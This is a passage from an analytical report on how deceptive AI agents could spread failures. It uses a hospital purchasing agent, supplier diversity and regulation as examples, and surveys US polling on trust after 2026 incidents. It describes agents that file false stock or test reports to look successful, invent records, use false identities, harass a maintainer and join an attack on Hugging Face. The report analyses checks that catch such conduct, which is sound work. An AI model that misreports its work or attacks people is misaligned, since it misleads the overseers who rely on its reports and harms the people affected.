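A manual fallback lets people keep a service running without the machine. In the network models, it makes some dependent nodes independent, which is why the computers in the earlier table could survive heavier losses. Thapa and colleagues include safe fallback among their defences against a loss of human control.

A fallback works only if staff still know how to use it, and they could practise by counting by hand one day a month. If the hospital places ten orders a day and each count costs £30, each practice day would cost £300, or £3,600 over a year. That is worthwhile if it prevents four shortages a year costing £1,000 each.

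Hospitals that can fall back on counting by hand may withdraw sooner, but each withdrawal does less damage because the hospital can still order saline. On balance this is an improvement, provided the hospitals don't all depend on the same few temporary workers.

Independent measurements can check an agent's report without relying on the agent. For example, a scale under the shelf can confirm the purchasing agent's stock report, which the agent's own log cannot do. If FirstEnergy's alarm system had sent operators a routine signal every minute, a missing signal would have warned them that the system might have failed.

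Spot checks cost less than checking everything but take longer to find a problem. Suppose the agent sends the hospital ten reports a day, and on average one is false. Recounting every order would cost £300 a day and find a false report in about a day on average. Recounting one order in ten would cost £30 a day but take about ten days. If the hospital has only three days of saline, it needs to recount about a third of its orders to find a false report within three days on average.

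The Horizon case also shows that a measurement helps only if people are willing to accept it over the computer's figure. When a subpostmaster's count of the cash in the till differed from Horizon's figure, the Post Office treated the difference as evidence against the subpostmaster. A hospital should decide in advance which figure it will believe when a count of the stock on the shelf differs from the agent's figure, and who will investigate.

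### Diverse suppliers

Using several suppliers makes small failures more common and total failures much rarer. Suppose 40 hospitals divide themselves equally among suppliers whose models each fail on 1% of nights, for unrelated reasons:

| Number of suppliers | Nights when at least one model fails | Nights when all 40 hospitals are affected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 2% | 1 in 10,000 |
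| 4 | 3.9% | 1 in 100 million |

With four suppliers, a failure occurs nearly four times as often, but it usually affects only ten hospitals, and the other 30 can help them. The last column depends heavily on the assumption that failures are unrelated, which may be false if the suppliers all adapt the same underlying model.

A hospital that buys AI services from two suppliers may not be able to tell whether both use the same model. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that no single company in an AI supply chain has a complete picture of the system. The developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how customers will use it, and customers may never hear of those weaknesses. Thapa and colleagues recommend a list of the components in each AI product. A hospital could then check whether its two suppliers use different models.

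Diversity also has drawbacks, because staff have to learn several systems and each new connection is another route for a false report. Nagaraj and Lee nevertheless conclude that monitoring cannot remove the risk from a shared model, and that only limiting dependence on it in advance can. This conclusion rests partly on their assumption that some harmful actions happen too quickly for anyone to review. A hospital with a week of stock has time to detect many errors, so monitoring may be more useful there than at a bank whose agents make payments in seconds.

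### Rules for technology providers

Hospitals can arrange their own fallback, but they cannot inspect a developer's model or make suppliers disclose what they share. Reed and colleagues therefore argue that regulation should cover the companies that develop and adapt AI systems as well as the businesses that use them. Those businesses would keep the main responsibility, and each supplier would answer for the risks it creates or could prevent. They also argue that regulators should become more active, because reviewing an autonomous system's decisions afterwards does little to manage the risk.

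After the blackout, NERC found no specific procedure that required FirstEnergy to warn the regional grid operator that it had lost a critical control-room function. If FirstEnergy had known about the loss and passed on a warning, its neighbours could have watched its system more closely. To avoid a similar gap, AI providers could be required to tell every customer promptly when a model's status reports may be false.

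Such a warning could also lead many hospitals to switch off their agents at once. The provider should therefore say which reports are in doubt, and from what date, so hospitals can check those and keep using the rest. Hospitals would also need working fallbacks before the warning came.

Voluntary rules may not be enough. The first of the Task Force's 46 recommendations after the blackout was to replace the grid's voluntary reliability guidelines with mandatory rules. Whether anyone can impose mandatory rules on AI agents depends largely on where the agents operate. Reid and colleagues distinguish agents within one organisation, agents that several organisations run under agreed rules, and agents on the open internet with no central authority. Hospitals and suppliers that share an ordering platform could write a duty to warn into its terms, but there may be nobody who can impose that duty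 on the open internet.

### What experts expect

The models and historical cases don't give a probability that AI agents will cause a disaster of this kind. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) instead draws on the opinions of 272 experts, who took part in three rounds in late 2025 and rated 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. The study used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The study counted harm as catastrophic if it involved, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

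The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if organisations and governments carry on as usual. With practical safety measures in place, they still put all 24 above 5%, and five stayed above 10%. Multi-agent risks are one of the 24 but not one of those five, so the panel's average for them was between 5% and 10%.

These figures are opinions, and Saeri and colleagues caution that they are not calibrated frequencies. They also look high when combined. If the 24 risks were independent and each had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one would be 71%. The experts may have counted the same imagined disaster under several headings, since an attack by a group of agents could fit more than one. The $100 billion threshold for a catastrophe is also high, at ten times the upper estimate of what the 2003 blackout cost the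 US. The survey is evidence that many specialists take multi-agent failures seriously, but it does little to establish how likely such failures are.

### What would make a failure last

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish a severe disaster from an irreversible collapse, in which people permanently lose the capacity to preserve or restore a viable civilisation. They require separate evidence for each stage between an initial failure and a permanent loss. By that standard, the blackout is evidence that a failure can spread, but not that recovery can become impossible, because engineers restored most of the power within days.

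Repairing the damage from Horizon has taken far longer. More than 500 subpostmasters brought a group claim in 2017, and most of their £58 million settlement went on legal fees. Compensation schemes had awarded over £1 billion by June 2025. *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* (Hyde, 2026) describes how the victims' ordeal continued after the faults came to light and courts began to overturn convictions. According to *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation*, another Computer Weekly article, the police hope to send their files to prosecutors by early 2028. They have 111 investigators, say they need 210, and warn of a delay of up to five years without the extra staff.

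False records of the past are likely to do more lasting damage than false reports about the present, especially where the agent keeps the only record, because people can't go back and measure the past. A hospital that discovers a year of false stock reports can correct its figures in a day by counting the shelves. If an agent had instead invented a year of patients' blood pressure readings, the hospital could take new readings but never recover that year's real ones. Backups would not help if they contained the same false entries.

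Recovery also becomes harder when people lose the means to work without the failed system. If hospitals have dismissed the staff who knew how to count and order stock, they have to train replacements during the shortage. If the suppliers' agents accept orders only from other agents, even trained staff cannot buy saline. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that handing decisions to AI systems becomes a permanent loss of control only if people have no realistic way to take those decisions back. A hospital can test its ability to do so by switching its agent off for a day while nothing is wrong and checking whether the saline still arrives.

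## What has happened to trust and institutions so far

The attack on Hugging Face and the false identities in the British test both date from the summer of 2026. If step 3 of the claim holds for a whole society, trust in AI should have fallen once these events became public. American surveys, which give the most detailed record, show that much of the growth in distrust came before that summer. People have kept using AI anyway.

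### Surveys before and after the summer

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, so survey answers given before then cannot be reactions to that news, even if the survey was published later. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reported that 60% of US adults were uncomfortable with AI doing tasks such as diagnosis, twice the share who were comfortable. It was published on 29 October, but its 3,488 participants had answered between 22 and 28 June.

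In the same June survey, 52% of respondents were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021 (Pew Research Center, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, 2026). Among people aged 30 and over, most of the rise came in the first two years. The 2021 question was worded slightly differently, with a short definition and a reference to "artificial intelligence computer programs" (Roser, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, 2026).

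The polling company Gallup asks more directly about trust. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 27% of people trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. Among adults under 30, the figure fell from 30% to 20%. Gallup surveyed people in early May, before the summer's incidents, so researchers who compare 2025 with autumn 2026 could wrongly blame those incidents for this earlier decline.

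The survey in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) was conducted closer to the incidents and had a stronger design, because 1,241 of its participants answered in both spring and summer. But the second round ended on 19 July, one day too early to capture reactions to the incidents.

Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* describes a poll in which Ipsos asked registered voters whether AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind. Ipsos asked the question in August 2025 and again over six days ending on 5 October 2026.

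| Survey | What people were asked | Sample | Dates compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Whether they are more concerned or excited about AI in daily life | 3,488 adults in 2026 | November 2021 and June 2026 | More concerned: 37%, then 52% |
| Gallup | Whether they trust businesses to use AI responsibly | 3,270 adults in 2026 | 2025 and May 2026 | Trust "a lot" or "some": 31%, then 27% |
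| Gallup | Whether AI does more harm or good | 3,270 adults in 2026 | 2025 and May 2026 | More harm: 31%, then 39% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | What effect AI will have on the US over ten years | 1,330 adults, then 1,320 | February–March and June–July 2026 | Negative: 41.9%, then 39.5% |
| Reuters | Whether AI could get out of control and risk humanity's future | Registered voters | August 2025 and autumn 2026 | Agree: roughly the same, 62% in 2026 |

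The last row is weak evidence against a collapse of trust. If each poll had 1,000 voters, a change of less than about four percentage points could easily be chance. The two polls were also fourteen months apart, so opinion could have improved and then worsened again. Someone who fears for humanity's future may still trust a chatbot to summarise a letter, so poll answers could stay the same while everyday trust fell.

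YouGov (2026) asked about trust itself in February, and 58% of Americans said they trusted AI not much or not at all. Repeating that question would be a better test. In 2025, the research organisation NORC also asked Americans about their use of AI and their trust in it, so its *AI Adoption Report* (2026) offers another starting point.

Some evidence suggests that opinion did move after the summer. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes a September poll in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. A rise in concern is compatible with the steady answer in the Reuters poll, because people who already feared AI may now think the danger is more serious. YouGov ran its poll while leaders of AI companies were publicly warning about their own technology, so even a sharp rise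 that month could have been caused more by the warnings than by the agents.

### Different questions can create a trend

Comparing different surveys is an unreliable way to fill the gaps, because wording can change the answers more than events do. In Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* (2026), most Americans called AI's effect on society mixed, while 35% called it negative and 10% positive. In an October poll that Ipsos ran for ABC News and *The Washington Post*, 57% said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026).

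Negative answers rose from 35% in Pew's survey to 57% in the October poll, but that doesn't by itself show a surge of hostility. Positive answers rose even more, from 10% to 42%, because nearly everyone in the October poll chose a side. Pew's survey offered a middle answer, and 37% of people chose it.

Questions about human extinction vary just as much. Three polls within about six weeks give these figures:

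- 73% were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival, in a September poll by Quinnipiac University that Roser cites.
- 62% of voters said that AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind, in the Reuters poll.
- 33% saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI, in the October poll for ABC News.

Public opinion did not halve in that time. People can be concerned about something without thinking it likely, so the first question is easier to agree with than the third.

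Poll results also depend on how participants are recruited. Roser used only surveys that choose people at random, and left out panels that anyone can join. In an extreme example he gives, 20% of Americans under 30 in a poll of volunteers agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but only 3% did when Pew put the same question to a random sample. YouGov recruits volunteers and adjusts the results to match the population, so its figures need more caution than Pew's or Gallup's.

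### Jobs, privacy and deception

None of these questions asks whether people expect an AI system to lie to them. Annenberg's summer survey asked about AI's effect on six areas of life over ten years:

| Area | Expect a negative effect |
|---|---|
| Personal privacy and data security | 69% |
| Children's safety online | 61% |
| Employment and jobs | 58% |
| Accuracy of news and information online | 51% |
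| Environmental protection | 48% |
| Education and skills | 40% |

Concern about the accuracy of information comes closest to concern about deception by AI agents, but it also covers chatbots' mistakes and fakes that people make with AI. Privacy and jobs each worried more people.

Concern about jobs may explain much of the distrust that Gallup measured. Among adults under 30, trust in businesses fell by ten points in the year to May 2026, while the share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75%. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which describes a September poll of 2,051 adults, found that people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways. But the link could run in the opposite direction, because people who already dislike AI may be readier to believe that it will take jobs. Gallup could learn more by surveying the same people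 twice and checking whether those who become worried about jobs are the ones who then lose trust.

After the summer, most people in the CBS News poll worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, though even more worried about people using AI to harm others. In the ABC News poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, compared with 65% for the loss of many jobs. The attack on Hugging Face may have influenced the answers in both polls. But each poll asked its question only once, and people have feared computer hacking for decades.

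A better survey would describe an everyday report, such as an AI agent telling a hospital that it has checked the stock. It would ask people how likely the report is to be true and, if it were false, whether they would suspect that the agent had made a mistake or had made the claim to look successful. If more people gave the second answer after a scandal, that would be evidence that deception had damaged trust.

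Trust in an institution can also change for reasons unrelated to its use of AI. Polling by the Associated Press and NORC (AP-NORC, 2026) found that the share of Democrats with at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies fell from 72% in 2024 to 41% in 2026. Among Republicans, it rose from 26% to 49%. Between those polls, the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican. If an agency had started using deceptive agents during that period, a poll of Democrats alone would have made the agents' damage to trust look much larger than it was.

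### Use has grown without trust

Distrust has not kept most people away from AI. In YouGov's February poll, 63% of Americans had used AI and 58% had little or no trust in it, so at least 21% were in both groups. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that use was increasing while opinions worsened and trust stayed low.

AP-NORC found that daily use of chatbots rose from 6% of adults in 2024 to 11% in 2026, and use of AI search results from 7% to 15%. *Pew*, Tynes's article on Pew's surveys, reports that about half of adults used chatbots by June 2026, up from a third two years earlier, and that nearly one in four used them every day. Pew's figure for daily chatbot use is higher than AP-NORC's, but both organizations found that it has increased.

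Businesses have moved the same way. In a regular US Census Bureau survey, the share using AI rose from 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026. OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. Neither figure is a good test of how people reacted to the summer's events, because the Census figure stops in July and someone who goes from asking a chatbot twenty questions a week to asking one still counts as a weekly user.

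The exception is Annenberg's survey, in which the share of adults who used AI almost every day fell from 22% to 16% between the spring and summer of 2026, and the share who had not used it in the past month rose from 16% to 21%. The report includes no significance tests for these changes, but a rough calculation from its sample sizes and weighting suggests that neither is likely to be due to chance.

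The fall in daily use may be a small withdrawal, but the incidents can't have caused it, because the survey ended before OpenAI traced the attack to its agents. Daily use dropped from 25% to 14% among adults under 30, so students being on holiday may explain part of the fall, but not all of it, because daily use also fell from 17% to 11% among people aged 65 and over.

General opinion of AI did not worsen between the two rounds, but the gap between heavy users and non-users grew. In the spring, 46% of non-users and 34% of heavy users expected AI to have a negative effect on the country. By the summer, the figures were 54% and 29%.

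One possible reason is that people who disliked AI stopped using it. They would then count as non-users, which would widen the gap without changing the overall average. But the groups were small, and the change in the gap could be due to chance. Annenberg could settle this with its existing data by checking whether the people who stopped using AI had been more negative about it in the spring than those who kept using it.

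The survey could detect a rapid change of opinion, because over the same four months it recorded a rise from 49% to 61% in opposition to new data centres in people's own areas. Neighbours can oppose a specific data centre at a public meeting, but someone who distrusts AI in general may not know what to stop doing.

### Why people have not left

Perhaps people haven't heard about the incidents. In Annenberg's summer survey, 24% had heard little or nothing about AI, and news of a particular attack on a software company probably reached fewer people than news about AI in general. That would explain why opinions stayed the same, but it offers little reassurance, because a deception that directly affected millions of people would be much harder to miss.

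The October polls fit poorly with another possible explanation, that people know but don't care. In the Reuters poll, 57% of voters said the Trump administration had not taken the risks of AI seriously enough or at all, and 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter regulation. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) puts the share who think so at 64%.

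However, people may care about AI in general but see no reason to change their own habits. The agents attacked Hugging Face and misled a software maintainer, but someone who uses a chatbot to plan meals was not a victim of either. In the October poll for ABC News, 50% of respondents said AI was good for them personally, but only 42% said it was good for society.

People may also use AI because they can't avoid it. AI search results appear above ordinary ones even when no one asked for them, and employees may have to use whatever system their employer has bought. If this is the main reason use has grown, the growth is weak evidence of trust, and many people could stop quickly if a good alternative appeared. The fall in use that Annenberg recorded suggests that at least some people can stop.

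The polls also suggest that people are turning to politics instead of abandoning AI. Respondents to the CBS News poll wanted AI to slow down, and they wanted government and companies to share responsibility for managing it. Very few wanted to stop it completely. Yam and colleagues found a similar preference in healthcare, where people were open to AI for many tasks if a person reviewed its work.

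Demand for human checks is good for the stability of services, since a patient who insists on one is still using the hospital. But a human check helps against hidden deception only if it is more than a formality, and most people in the tests with hijacked agents missed the attacks.

Each of these explanations could be true of different people. A survey could distinguish them by asking whether someone has heard of the attack, whether it changed their view of the AI they use, and whether they could manage without that AI for a week. Among people who have heard of the attack, those whose view changed but who couldn't manage without the AI are trapped, while those whose view didn't change and who could manage without it have decided to stay.

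### Open-source software as a small case

The maintainers of an open-source project can stop accepting code from strangers without waiting for a new law or an employer's permission. They can also close a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. If they withdrew in either way because AI agents had deceived them, this would be step 4 on a small scale.

The case of the matplotlib agent known as "Rathbun" is poor evidence of this. Its attack on Scott Shambaugh in February 2026 was mostly open, and he had already refused its code. A project that banned agents in response would be reacting to harassment. The British test did involve deception, but the project's maintainer also refused the code, so the project had nothing to recover from.

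Maintainers can also have good reason to stop accepting outside proposals when nobody has deceived them. Suppose a project receives 20 proposed changes a week and ten are useful. Each takes an hour to review, and each useful one saves the maintainers three hours of work, so they spend 20 hours and save 30. Agents then make proposals easy to write, and the project receives 60 a week, of which 14 are useful. The maintainers now spend 60 hours to save 42, and would do better to review none of them.

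Deception can produce the same result even if the number of proposals stays the same. Suppose the project still receives 20 proposals, but so many falsely claim to have passed tests that the maintainers repeat every test. If each review now takes two hours, they spend 40 hours on reviews to save 30 hours of work. In both cases, honest contributors lose their access too.

The two problems need different remedies. A limit on proposals per person would help with the first but not the second, while an automatic test on the project's own computers would mainly help with the second. A maintainer's records should show which problem is worse. If the number of proposals tripled and the time per review stayed the same, volume is the more likely cause.

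False security reports are harder to classify. A flaw that a language model invents may be confabulation. If someone reports that flaw to collect a reward, knowing it may be false, that person is the one deceiving the maintainers. Closing the bounty program removes this incentive, but it also ends payments to people who find real flaws.

### How companies and governments responded

After the summer's incidents, the companies that had built the agents also paused or stopped some of their own work. The news outlet Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused training of its latest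 models again after further incidents.

These pauses resemble customers withdrawing from a supplier they no longer trust, but the developers had direct evidence about their own systems and could pause the work that worried them while leaving other services running. A hospital that switches off its purchasing agent has far less information and may have no replacement. Training a new model can also wait, because no hospital depends on an unreleased model.

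A pause could still alarm customers, much as new limits at a bank might alarm its depositors. The Reuters poll provides a little evidence that voters, at least, weren't alarmed. It began on 30 September, after all these pauses, and found that about the same share of people feared losing control of AI as a year earlier.

| Incident | Did trust fall? | Who stepped back? | Did a dependent service fail? | What limited the effect? |
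|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public attack on the matplotlib maintainer | The polls do not isolate it | The maintainer had already refused the code | Refusing the code left the existing software as it was | A person reviewed the code first |
| False identities in the British test | The polls do not isolate it | The maintainer refused the code | AISI found no evidence of real-world harm | Someone challenged the code in public |
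| Attack on Hugging Face | Fear of losing control of AI stayed roughly the same | OpenAI paused some of its training | The August pause affected models still in training | The developer could pause that work without withdrawing its released models |

Government responses are also hard to trace to a loss of trust. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, opened an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI developers. But Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that the investigation was under way before OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the attack, so the disclosure can't have prompted it, though it may have made it more urgent.

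In late September, six leading AI companies agreed with President Trump on voluntary safety principles, which include working with independent auditors to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. According to Reuters, the agreement sets no consequences for companies that don't comply, and Congress had not agreed on a law limiting the technology. Audits could give customers a reason to keep using honest agents after a scandal, but only if auditors can publish bad results as well as good ones. A hospital deciding whether to switch off its purchasing agent would need to know what the auditor tested, and whether that included the reports the hospital relies on.
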